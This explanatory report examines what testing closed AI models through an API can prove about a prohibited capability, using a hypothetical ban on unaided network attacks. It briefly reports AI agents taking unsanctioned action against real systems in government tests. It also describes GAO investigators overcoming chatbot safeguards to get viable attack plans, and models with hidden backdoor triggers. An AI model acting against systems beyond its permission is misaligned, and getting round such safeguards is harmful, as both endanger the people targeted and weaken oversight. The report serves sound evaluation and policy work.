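# What testing through an API can and cannot show about a prohibited capability in a closed AI model

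## What is being tested when someone queries a closed model?

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model, look inside it and change it. Some developers publish their weights for download. OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that build some of the most capable models, keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers and sell access to the models. These are called closed models. Customers use them through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a request over the internet, and the developer's servers run the model and send back a reply.

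Closed models pose a problem for any law or treaty that would forbid AI models with certain dangerous abilities, because someone has to check whether a model has the ability, and most outsiders can test it only through the API. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessments today rely on public information and publicly available products. How much a tester can learn through the API depends on what sits between the API and the weights, and on exactly what the law forbids.

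### Who wants to test, and why the weights stay closed

National regulators are the obvious candidates to test closed models, but many of them face models built by companies in other countries. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined jurisdictions that host no frontier developer (a company training models at the leading edge) and found none outside the European Union that imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. A regulator that cannot require an evaluation may have to test the model through an ordinary customer account.

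A treaty partner would have a similar interest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists regular testing of large models for risks to international security among the rules that states might one day adopt. A government that agreed to such a rule would want to know whether companies in the other treaty countries were following it. Independent evaluators, the research institutes and nonprofit groups that test models and publish what they find, also have an interest. Brundage and colleagues note that when developers show these evaluators more than the public sees, they typically do so under one-off contracts whose terms rarely become public.

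Developers limit access partly for commercial reasons, because weights cost a great deal to produce and very little to copy. They also have security reasons, which *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes. An outsider who sees the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its architecture. An evaluator with bad intentions could use a helpful-only version, one without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, for a real cyberattack. Once a copy of the weights leaks, the developer can no longer filter what people ask of it or close their accounts. Charnock and colleagues think that companies could manage most of these risks, for instance by letting evaluators work with a model's internals through a special API without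 giving them the weights.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) uses three terms from security and software testing to describe a tester's access to a model. With black-box access, testers send inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities behind each word of a reply, or some of the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes. White-box access covers the full system: weights, activations, gradients (which show how a small change in each number would change the result) and the freedom to train the model further (fine-tuning). The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results, which is separate from how much of the model's inside a tester can see.

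Papers define the categories of access slightly differently. Casper and colleagues exclude fine-tuning from grey-box access, while Charnock and colleagues include fine-tuning on the tester's own data and base three access levels (AL1 to AL3) on their version of the categories.

A bigger source of confusion is that "black-box" can describe different kinds of access. For Charnock and colleagues, black-box access before release can include a helpful-only version, snapshots from various points in training, or a switch that turns the filters off. A tester with an ordinary paid account has none of these, and they put such testers in a separate class, below black-box access. But both kinds of tester send and read text, so both could truthfully write "black-box" in a report, even though one examined a model with its protections off and the other examined the finished product.

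### Capability, behaviour and use

A rule about computer intrusion might forbid a use, a behaviour or a capability. A ban on the use would prohibit people from employing an AI model to break into, say, a hospital's records. A ban on the behaviour would prohibit an AI system from entering a computer without authorisation, whatever its user asks for. A ban on the capability would prohibit any model that is able to carry out the intrusion, even if it never does so.

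The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) separates uses from behaviours in this way and lists breaking into computer systems among the behaviours a rule might prohibit. Such behaviour already occurs. Schwab and colleagues cite accounts from July 2026 in which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, and two developers described AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. UK AISI recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs.

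Schwab and colleagues point out that a ban on a use requires policing what people do, whereas a ban on a capability implies examining the model beforehand. In the jurisdictions they studied, bans on uses are nearly four times as common as bans on capabilities, so regulators have less practice with the kind of ban that depends most on testing.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines a system's capabilities as what it can do under ideal conditions, and its propensities as what it tends to do in real deployment, with ordinary prompts and safety mechanisms in place. A commercial API provides deployment conditions, so a tester who uses one to measure a capability has to infer what the model could do under ideal conditions from what it does under ordinary ones.

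Lawmakers could require a guarantee that a model lacks a dangerous ability, or accept a weaker one about its propensities, under which the model may have the ability as long as it reliably declines to use it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers what guarantees rival states could give each other about their AI systems, finds problems with both. Making a model refuse reliably is an unsolved technical problem. Guaranteeing that an ability is absent may require actively removing it, because dangerous abilities can appear as a by-product of general improvement.

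A hypothetical rule might say that no AI model may be able to complete a simulated attack on a company network without human help. To test this, an evaluator sets up virtual machines that imitate a firm's staff computers and servers, gives the model a goal such as copying a protected file, and gives it no further help. Because the rule concerns a capability, a model that can complete the attack breaches it even if no customer ever asks for one. The rule largely meets the World Economic Forum's requirement that a prohibition be clear and measurable, since the model either gets the file or does not. The Forum cites advice on weapons of mass destruction as a harder case, because what counts as effective advice depends on who receives it. Real legislation would still have to specify the network's defences, the number of attempts and the computing budget.

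### The path of one request

Suppose a tester has built the simulated network and now asks a commercial service to attack it. The path below combines what OpenAI and Anthropic have published about their services. The order is simplified, and some checks run more than once.

A tester first needs an account with the right permissions. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes checks on business records and a physical government ID, sometimes with a selfie, for certain models and features. Staff cannot manually override the outcome. For security work, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, both access and the model's behaviour depend on which organisation and project the company has approved. Approval may change nothing at first, because the controls for reduced refusals are initially off, according to *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, OpenAI's guide to its access programme for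 cyber defenders.

Developers next filter the request with classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists categories for cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, plus a general one for other harms. Harmless security work can also trigger the cyber category, so a request to attack a simulated network may never reach the model.

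The service then selects the model that will answer. If the filter declines a request, Anthropic's service can send it to another Claude model, provided the customer has turned on that option. Later requests in that conversation may go straight to the substitute for about an hour. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that the response identifies the model that replied and that UK AISI's testing software records it. An OpenAI model name can also point to different models, depending on the customer's approved access.

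The model that receives the request may also receive a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed ahead of the user's words. A tester using somebody else's product may never see it. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose it to evaluators because when a model fails to answer a dangerous question, the cause could be either a lack of ability or a safety instruction in the prompt.

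The model itself processes the request only at this stage, and its training may lead it to refuse. OpenAI reports that it trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of 2026, to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. If the model reasons before answering, the tester may not see that reasoning. Anthropic never returns the raw chain of thought for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5; customers get a summary if they ask for one, and otherwise an empty field.

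A network attack takes many steps, and a model that produces text cannot act on a network directly. The model writes a command, and software around it (the harness) runs the command and returns the result to the model as new input. This loop gives the developer more places to intervene. OpenAI monitors all tool use in its external deployment of Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that when the safeguards flag a task, users of ChatGPT or of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, may be able to review the action, but a task run through the API stops.

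The last check is on the model's reply. Anthropic runs classifiers on the text as it streams to the customer and can cut it off partway. OpenAI can also send some customers an error in the middle of a reply.

A tester receives text, a refusal or an error. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box access hides which subsystems a service contains and prevents anyone from studying a filter apart from the model. Labels on the output help, but the developer decides whether to attach them. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards against its use in developing frontier language models, and users could not see when these safeguards acted. After complaints, the company apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible. It explained, as quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (Willison (2026)), that people can probe visible safeguards, so those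 take longer to get right, while invisible ones allowed a quick launch with few false alarms. This is a reasonable engineering argument, but for a few days an outside tester could have triggered a safeguard without any sign that it was there.

### Four claims that a test report can blur

After a test of this kind, a report might make any of four claims about the simulated attack:

1. The service completes it.
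2. The service does not complete it.
3. The model behind the service cannot complete it.
4. No model that the developer holds can complete it.

A single well-documented run can show that the service can complete the attack. The evaluator needs a log of the commands, proof that the model reached its goal, and assurance that no person helped. The evaluator does not yet need to know which filter or model did what, because the claim is about the service as a whole.

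The claim that the service does not complete the attack covers every request a customer could send, including those the tester never tried. Casper and colleagues consider it infeasible to understand a system completely from its inputs and outputs, because there are far too many possible inputs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. It gives the example of a system that consistently supplied bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which was discovered only after release. The service also changes over time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

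The claim that the model cannot complete the attack is stronger still. If it is true, a service running only that model will not complete the attack either. But a service's failure to complete the attack does not show that the model can't, because a filter or a trained refusal could be stopping it. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same capabilities, but Fable 5 has safety classifiers and is widely available, while Mythos 5 lacks those classifiers and is available only to a limited group of customers. A tester who saw the classifiers on Fable 5 block every stage of the attack could report accurately on that service without knowing whether the model could have completed the attack.

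The hypothetical rule is worded "no model", so a developer complies only if the claim is true of every model it holds. Testing through the API provides almost no evidence about that, because a request can reach only the models that the developer has connected to the tester's account. Other models certainly exist. For example, OpenAI requires separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist model that it classes at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk on its own scale. A developer may also hold helpful-only versions, training snapshots and unannounced systems.

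Brundage and colleagues argue that audits should cover a company's internal use of AI as well as its products, because a model can cause harm without going on sale. An auditor would then need to know that the company had disclosed everything it had. They propose four levels of assurance for such audits, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They say that neither that level nor the one below it is yet technically or organisationally feasible.

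## What does a success prove, and what does a run of failures prove?

A model that breaks into the test network once without help is able to do so, and failed runs before or after don't change this. Failures can show that the ability is rare or unreliable under the conditions tested, but not that it is absent.

*What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities, showing that it is at least this good, but not an upper bound. Someone with better tools or more patience may get more out of the same model.

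If a law forbids a capability, an outsider with an ordinary account can sometimes prove a breach without the developer's cooperation, but can never prove compliance that way. A claimed success can still be mistaken, so a regulator would want to check it before accusing a company.

### Checking a claimed success

A skilled person can carry a weak model through a hard task by correcting its errors, picking the one good suggestion out of ten, or supplying a step it missed. So a regulator should check what the human tester contributed. This check is fairly easy on a simulated network, because the evaluator can state the goal at the start and then do nothing. It is much harder when the model is advising a person, because the person has to do part of the work.

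The model may also have had access to the answers. Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include a published solution to the test. A model with web access can look the solution up during the run, and an evaluator can accidentally leave it in a file on one of the simulated machines. How much this matters depends on the rule. A model that recites a known solution has completed the attack, but its success doesn't show that it could attack an unfamiliar network. If the rule forbids giving dangerous advice, a model that copies the advice from a website still breaks the rule.

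Grading is simple when a program can check the result, such as whether a protected file has turned up outside the network. Written answers are harder to grade. A model guessing on a four-option multiple-choice question will be right a quarter of the time, so one correct answer shows little. An expert has to judge free-form advice, because language models write fluently even when they are wrong.

Finally, the evaluator may need to know what would have happened without the AI model. If people do equally well with a search engine, the model has added little. Researchers call the improvement a model provides "uplift", and they measure it by giving the same task to people with and without the model. A rule about attacks the model carries out unaided doesn't require a comparison group of people, since no person does the work. Running the harness without the model, or with a much weaker one, is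 still worthwhile to check that a success doesn't come mainly from the surrounding software.

### The GAO tests

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for the US Congress, tried to get dangerous help from AI models through ordinary customer accounts. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), dated 16 October and made public on 18 November, describes the results. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO to examine the malicious use of AI. The developers did not know about the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

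GAO chose the four most used services as of April 2026, which were Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. After talking to experts, it chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two services to each scenario and published the results under the letters A to D, so readers cannot tell which service produced which results.

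All four services supplied information that GAO judged usable for an attack, each in less than 12 hours. They suggested methods and specific targets, and three also suggested when to act. Safeguards on every service intervened by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators overcame them every time. GAO withheld the prompts and techniques it used.

GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. According to FedScoop, GAO official Kevin Walsh said the experts had confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect. The checks also found mistakes. One proposed date did not coincide with a scheduled event, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned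 U.S. terror attack* (2026) mentions a map with misplaced roads and a site where high walls would have hidden the targets. GAO concluded that the plans were "largely viable", though it modified some of its checks for safety reasons and did not test every instruction. Nobody can verify a bombing plan as directly as a stolen file, so a finding of this kind will always depend on expert judgement.

It is less clear how much of the planning the investigators did themselves. MeriTalk (2026), a news site that covers government technology, says they assembled the plans from the services' replies, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI objected that GAO's report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from everything else. GAO replied by pointing to further information in its methodology and said that ChatGPT did eventually provide information that someone could use in an attack.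 This supports the claim that ChatGPT gave out dangerous information, but it doesn't fully support the stronger claim in GAO's summary that the platforms generated the attack plans. A law against models that can plan an attack unaided would require evidence for the stronger claim.

Anthropic pointed out that GAO had no baseline without AI and therefore no measure of uplift, FedScoop reports. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its investigation, according to IBTimes UK. Yet GAO's report does claim a speed advantage. In a passage quoted by CBS News, it acknowledges that the details "were not novel" and that many are on the internet, then states that plans that could have taken weeks or months took hours with AI. Without a group of people doing the same task unaided, "weeks or months" is an estimate. It may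 well be a good one, but a company accused of breaking a law about uplift would dispute it.

MeriTalk reports that GAO agreed with some of Anthropic's other criticisms, accepting that the tests captured one point in time, had too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between the services. Each service went through only one test. One success in one attempt shows that success is possible, but it is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. Treating the four tests as draws from a single population would raise that lower bound to 47%, but this is hard to justify because the services and scenarios differed.

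In an interview that FedScoop describes, Walsh said one company had looked at more than 300 prompts that GAO had sent and told the agency that about a third of the answers were harmless, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something less harmful. His response was that the investigators had got what they were after anyway. OpenAI reviewed 325 responses, according to IBTimes UK, and FedScoop reports that OpenAI considered three responses to fall short of its policies. If those three were among the 325, the company would count fewer than 1% of the replies as failures of its safeguards. It is reasonable to report a low percentage as a measure of how a service treats its customers, but it doesn't refute a finding of capability, because a person planning an attack can ignore the useless replies.

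OpenAI then sent the same requests to its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and said that the model generally produced more refusals and safer alternatives. According to IBTimes UK, nobody outside the company has verified this. Even if the claim is right, it only covers requests that GAO wrote while working with an older model. Somebody working with Astra from the start would see different replies and write different requests in response.

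Outsiders also cannot easily check GAO's work. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content from an AI system, but it said it could not verify the findings, according to CBS News. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* recounts that Anthropic asked for more detail so it could reproduce the results. GAO had good reason to keep its methods out of a public document, but an enforcement case would still need a confidential way to show the evidence to the developer or an independent expert. Testers also need to save each reply as it arrives. Two of the services later removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error, according to IBTimes UK.

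### Three successes in ten, and six in ten

A simulated network avoids several of these problems, since the evaluator can let the model run without intervening and check automatically whether it reached its goal. UK AISI has such a network, called a range, on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. The institute has reported three completed attacks in one set of ten runs and six in another.

Either result establishes the capability on that range if the successes pass the checks above, because a model is very unlikely to get through 32 steps of an attack by guessing. But ten runs give only a rough idea of how often the attack would succeed.

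A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as the range of true success rates that are reasonably consistent with the observed count. The 95% interval is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten runs and about 26% to 88% for six in ten, so the two overlap a great deal. If the true rate had been 45% in both sets of runs, a gap of three or more successes would still have appeared by chance about a quarter of the time. These figures alone therefore don't show that the attack had become twice as likely to succeed.

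A smaller test could easily have missed the capability. If the true success rate was 30%, an evaluator who stopped after three runs would have had a 34% chance of seeing only failures (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). With ten runs, that chance would have been about 3%.

A single success in ten runs would also have established the capability, but it would be compatible with a true rate of only about 0.5%, or one success in 200 attempts. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a model that succeeds so rarely is "able" to carry out the attack. This is one reason a rule should state how many attempts the model gets.

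Counting only completed attacks also discards useful information. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model has the same chance of passing each of the 32 steps and cannot retry a step. It must then pass each step about 96% of the time to finish 30% of its runs, and about 98% of the time to finish 60%. A model that passes each step 87% of the time finishes only about 1% of its runs, so ten runs would most likely all fail. An evaluator might then describe the model as unable to complete the attack, even though it is already competent at most of the individual steps and a modest improvement in the model or the harness could make it succeed regularly. Evaluators should therefore record how far each failed run got.

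### How much do failures rule out?

If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If they do all fail, the evaluator can exclude, at 95% confidence, any value of *p* that makes this chance smaller than 5%.

With ten failures in ten runs, the limit is about 26%. In other words, a model that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts could fail ten times in a row without this being especially surprising. (This is a one-sided bound, which places the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end. The intervals for three and six successes divide it between both ends.)

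The table applies the same formula to lower success rates.

| True chance of success per attempt | Chance that ten attempts all fail | Failures in a row needed to exclude this rate at 95% confidence | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 5% | 10 | almost 100% |
| 10% | 35% | 29 | almost 100% |
| 1% | 90% | about 300 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 99% | about 3,000 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | about 30,000 | 1% |

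Dividing three by the rate you want to exclude gives approximately the number of failures in the third column. For a rate of 1%, that is 300.

The last column shows why small rates matter. A user with a 1% chance per attempt who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An evaluator who ran the same test ten times would have a 90% chance of seeing no successes. Trying again is easy if the user wants a piece of text and can throw away the bad answers. It may be harder against a real company network, because a failed attack can alert the defenders and make the next one less likely to succeed. The 63% figure assumes that the chance stays at 1% on every attempt.

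Evaluators can afford many runs when a test consists of one question and one answer, but long tasks quickly make this impractical. If one attempt at a network attack took an hour, 30,000 attempts would occupy a single simulated network for more than three years. Evaluators can save time by running copies of the network in parallel, but they still have to pay for all the computing.

Ten failures provide some evidence that the success rate is low. The 26% limit is the highest rate still consistent with the data, and the most likely rate may be much lower. An evaluator who initially considered every rate from 0 to 100% equally plausible would, after ten failures, put the chance of success on the next attempt at one in twelve, or about 8%. If stronger models had also failed the test, the evaluator could reasonably estimate a lower chance. But that estimate depends partly on the evaluator's initial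 beliefs, and a government that distrusts the developer may start from different ones.

All of these figures depend on the failures being real attempts at the task. A refusal does not count, and neither does a run that ended because the evaluator's software crashed. The attempts also need to be independent. Three hundred runs that all fail because of the same mistake in the instructions provide little more information than one.

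More importantly, the figures apply only to the kind of request that the evaluator sampled. An evaluator could have sent the Morse code system from the Singapore Consensus 30,000 requests in plain English, received no bomb-making instructions, and correctly ruled out a success rate of 0.01% or higher for such requests. The system would still have answered the first request in Morse code. The figures are also specific to the harness and the time allowed for each run, since a model that fails 300 times with one set of tools may succeed quickly with another.

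An evaluator can put a statistical upper bound on how often one particular procedure succeeds. This is compatible with Barnett and Thiergart's claim that tests set only lower bounds, because a capability covers all the procedures that somebody might use, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

### What if the dangerous requests are rare in the test?

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, examines a mathematical version of the Morse code problem. He imagines a model with an internal switch that certain inputs, called triggers, turn on. The model behaves unsafely when the switch is on and exactly like a safe model otherwise. Triggers are rare among the test inputs but may be common in deployment.

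This does not require bad intent. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow. A customer who lives somewhere snowy will drive in that undertested condition on nearly every trip.

Srivastava wants to estimate deployment risk, the average harm per input once people are using the model, on a scale from 0 to 1. He writes ε for the share of triggers among test inputs, δ for their share in deployment, *L* for the difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs, and *m* for the number of queries. He proves separate results for passive and adaptive testers.

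A passive tester draws inputs at random from the test data. For this tester, the average error in the risk estimate is at least

(δ*L*/4) × (1 − ε)^*m*

for either the safe model or the unsafe one. The proof is fairly intuitive. The probability that all *m* queries miss the triggers is at least (1 − ε)^*m*. When they all miss, the safe and the unsafe model give identical replies, so the tester can only guess which one is on the other end. The risks of the two models differ by at least δ*L*. A tester who guesses will lean towards the wrong model half the time, and each wrong guess puts the estimate off by at least half of the difference. Half of a half gives the factor of one quarter.

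Suppose that one test input in 1,000 is a trigger (ε = 0.001), that one deployment input in five is a trigger (δ = 0.2), and that triggers always cause full harm while other inputs cause none (*L* = 1). The safe model has a risk of zero and the unsafe model has a risk of 20%. After 100 random queries, the chance of having missed every trigger is about 90%. The bound is then 0.05 × 0.90, so the tester's estimate of the risk will be off by at least 4.5 percentage points on average for at least one of the two models, however the tester analyses the replies.

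An adaptive tester chooses each query after seeing the earlier replies, and can go beyond the test data. Srivastava removes any advantage this gives by scattering the triggers with a random mathematical function, so that replies to ordinary inputs contain no clue about where the triggers are. Each new query has the same chance ε of hitting a trigger, however carefully the tester chose it, and the chance of finding any trigger in *m* queries is at most *m* × ε. In the numerical case, 100 queries have at most a 10% chance of finding one.

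The corresponding minimum error is (ε*L*/4) × (1 − *m*ε), or about 0.02 percentage points. It is small because randomly scattered triggers are, on average, as rare in deployment as in the test, so the unsafe model causes much less harm. An adaptive tester's chance of discovering the problem is hardly any better than before.

Srivastava also calculates how many random queries it takes to find a trigger. If one input in 1,000 is a trigger, finding one takes 1,000 queries on average. 2,996 queries are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and 4,606 are enough for a 99% chance. The table above uses the same calculation for rare successes instead of rare inputs.

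These theorems rely on strong assumptions, which limit what a regulator can conclude from them. They assume that the unsafe model behaves identically to a safe one on every non-trigger input and completely differently on triggers, and that the tester sees only outputs and has no sample of deployment inputs. Srivastava says that he constructs worst-case models and that his bounds do not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. The paper is a single-author preprint, and one of its later proofs, about inspecting a model's internals, still contains an abandoned calculation, though the results for passive and adaptive testers don't depend on that proof.

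Deployment risk, unlike capability, is an average over what users actually send. A ban on a capability can apply to a model even if nobody ever sends the request that reveals it. A tester who finds one trigger can prove a breach while still having a poor estimate of the average risk. For enforcing such a ban, the useful part of the theory is the chance of finding a trigger at all. The error bounds matter more to a regulator deciding whether a product is safe enough to sell.

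The assumption about adaptive testers looks the least realistic, because an ordinary model's replies often contain clues. A model may answer part of a question, or a slightly different one, and the tester can use that to decide what to ask next. The GAO investigators got what they wanted from each service within 12 hours. Even a far larger random sample of ordinary customers' messages would probably not have contained it.

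### Forecasting from near misses

Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to use such clues systematically. They address the problem that a behaviour that never appeared in testing may appear regularly after release, because a developer may test a model on a few thousand requests and then receive billions from customers.

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a harmless reply one time and a harmful one the next. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a request produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Most test requests have a tiny elicitation probability, but some have a slightly larger one, even if the harmful reply never appears during the test.

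The forecast uses the largest of these probabilities. The researchers found that the highest probability tends to grow in a regular way as the number of requests grows, so they could measure the pattern on a small set of requests and extend it to a much bigger one. Engineers do something similar when they use several decades of river measurements to estimate the worst flood in several centuries. The method predicted the appearance of unwanted behaviours, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, for up to 1,000 times as many requests as the researchers had tested.

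Forecasting from elicitation probabilities is a big improvement on counting failures. Two models may both produce no harmful replies in 1,000 requests, in which case the binomial formula gives the same result for both. But if the worst request has a one-in-a-hundred chance of producing the behaviour in one model and a one-in-a-billion chance in the other, a forecast based on these probabilities can distinguish them.

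The method still has limits for somebody testing a closed model. The tester has to measure very small probabilities, either from the model's own word probabilities, which a commercial service may not reveal, or by sending the same request many times. Future requests also have to resemble the tested ones, so the method would not have helped an evaluator who never thought of Morse code. For a 32-step attack, the evaluator would need the probability of an entire successful run, which is much harder to measure than that of one reply. A low forecast of how often something will happen is a better reason for confidence than a short list of failures, but it does not prove that the model lacks the capability.

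Jones et al. and Srivastava reach such different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about failed requests. In Srivastava's model, a failed request contains no information about the triggers, so there is no trend to extrapolate. The forecasting method of Jones et al. works only if failed requests differ in how close they came to succeeding. Accidental weaknesses from training will probably often produce such near misses, but someone hiding a capability on purpose would try to avoid them. Srivastava also has a theorem, based on cryptography, in which a tester without a secret key has almost no chance of finding the trigger in any feasible number of queries.

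## How do the developer's safeguards change what a tester sees?

The statistics in the previous section are valid only if the model really attempted the task each time it failed. On a commercial service, many failures occur without a real attempt, because developers build safeguards to stop the model from attempting the tasks that a ban on dangerous capabilities would cover.

A developer's safeguards can greatly change what a tester sees. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's current models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable 5.1, the widely available one, has stricter safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were a similar pair.

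Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off, giving it 250 attempts to turn known crashes in an old version of Firefox into working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to take control of other software. It succeeded 245 times, although the test left out some of the browser's usual defences. Anthropic published no such score for Fable 5.1. The filters on Fable 5.1 intervened so consistently in the company's cyber tests that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the tasks instead, and the results were nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8. An outsider who ran the Firefox test on Fable 5.1 through an ordinary account would mostly learn how good Opus 4.8 is at writing exploits.

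### How "will not" becomes "cannot"

When a test asks a model to attack a simulated network and steal a file, an automated scorer that checks only for the file gives a zero both to a model that refuses and to a model that tries but can't do it. Each kind of safeguard adds zeros in a different way.

Trained refusals are part of the weights, but how often they occur depends on the surrounding instructions. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 harmful requests in seven languages with the filters off. About 5.3% of the replies gave some help with the harm when there was no system prompt, compared with only about 0.5% with the system prompt from Anthropic's chat website. Anthropic grades these replies strictly, and many replies it marked as harmful discouraged the user. The weights were the same in both cases, so the system prompt didn't remove any of the model's knowledge.

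Filters apply the developer's policy, which may differ from the legal rule a tester has in mind. Fable 5.1's cyber filter has two stages. A probe reads the model's internal activations to pick out traffic that looks related to cybersecurity, then a separate language model helps decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic now lets all users of Fable 5.1 search source code for security flaws, which the filters on its predecessor, Fable 5, blocked more often. To a tester using the API, Fable 5.1 could therefore look much better than Fable 5 at finding flaws. But in one of Anthropic's tests without safeguards, Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of trials, compared with 80.0% for Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model.

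A filter has many chances to interrupt a long task. Suppose it has an independent 5% chance of stopping the model at each step of a 32-step attack. Only about 19% of runs would get through all the steps without a block (0.95³²). A model that would finish 60% of runs without the filter would finish about 12% with it. A tester who saw only the final scores might conclude that the model was rather poor at network attacks.

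Rate limits, which cap how much a customer can send in a given period, leave the tester with too few attempts, though they don't cause failures. Charnock and colleagues warn that they may prevent statistically significant results. Filters make this problem worse. Excluding a success rate of 1% takes about 300 failed attempts, so if a filter stops nine requests in ten, the tester has to send about 3,000 for 300 to reach the model.

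The developer may suspend the account long before the tester finishes, as happened during the GAO tests. The developer is probably most likely to do this when the requests look most dangerous, which may be just when the tester has found a promising approach, so the attempts the tester never got to make might have gone better than the earlier ones.

A developer's terms of service can deter testers from trying some tasks. A university or a foreign regulator may decide not to send a request that the usage policy prohibits, even if the target is only a simulated network. This leaves a milder set of tasks, and readers may not realise that the hard ones are missing because the results don't include requests that were never sent.

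### When a weaker model takes over

Fallback is the switch to another model after a filter flags a request. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 for certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model, and Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk ones. This design is sensible for customers because someone whose harmless question is flagged still gets an answer.

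Fallback, in which another model handles a flagged request, can mislead a tester more than a refusal. In the log, a model accepts the task, tries several approaches and fails. The failure reflects a real limit of Opus 4.8, not of the model the tester meant to test. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested an arrangement that sends flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged requests about biology or AI research to Claude Opus 5, a stronger model. Scores in different subjects could then come from different fallback models. Mythos 5.1 had no fallback in the same test, so a block stopped it from continuing.

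Companies and researchers who compare models had to account for Fable 5's safeguards when it came out in June 2026. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, explains that the API refused flagged requests, which evaluators could then retry on Opus 4.8 or count as failures. Some evaluators aimed for a "pure" score without any help from Opus 4.8, and others for a "practical" score that included refusals and fallbacks. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, switched flagged requests to Opus 4.8 automatically. It recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which answers were Fable 5's own.

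Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, published its Fable 5 score with the label "Opus 4.8 as fallback model". The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that fallback affected about 8% of the tasks in that ranking, mainly science questions, and 9% of those in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Anthropic had put the figure at under 5% of sessions. Both can be right, because ordinary use involves fewer exam-style science questions than these tests.

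A score labelled "with fallback" therefore reflects the answers of more than one model. This can matter even in a general ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* puts Fable 5.1 at 53 points with its default fallback and Opus 5 at 51, a gap small enough that a few per cent of substituted answers might affect it. The problem is far bigger in a test of a prohibited capability, because a filter should catch nearly every request.

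### A hundred attempts

In an invented example, a tester asks a service 100 times to attack the simulated network. The service refuses or blocks 90 of the attempts. The other ten run without interference, and four of them succeed.

An automated scorer would report four successes in 100, or 4%, which fairly describes how the service treated this tester. Among the runs that proceeded without interference, the success rate was four in ten, or 40%.

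From these data alone, the unprotected model's success rate on all 100 requests could be anywhere from 4%, if all 90 blocked attempts would have failed, to 94%, if they would all have succeeded. The gap between the lowest and highest possible rates always equals the share of attempts that were blocked, so the only way to narrow it is to find out more about those attempts.

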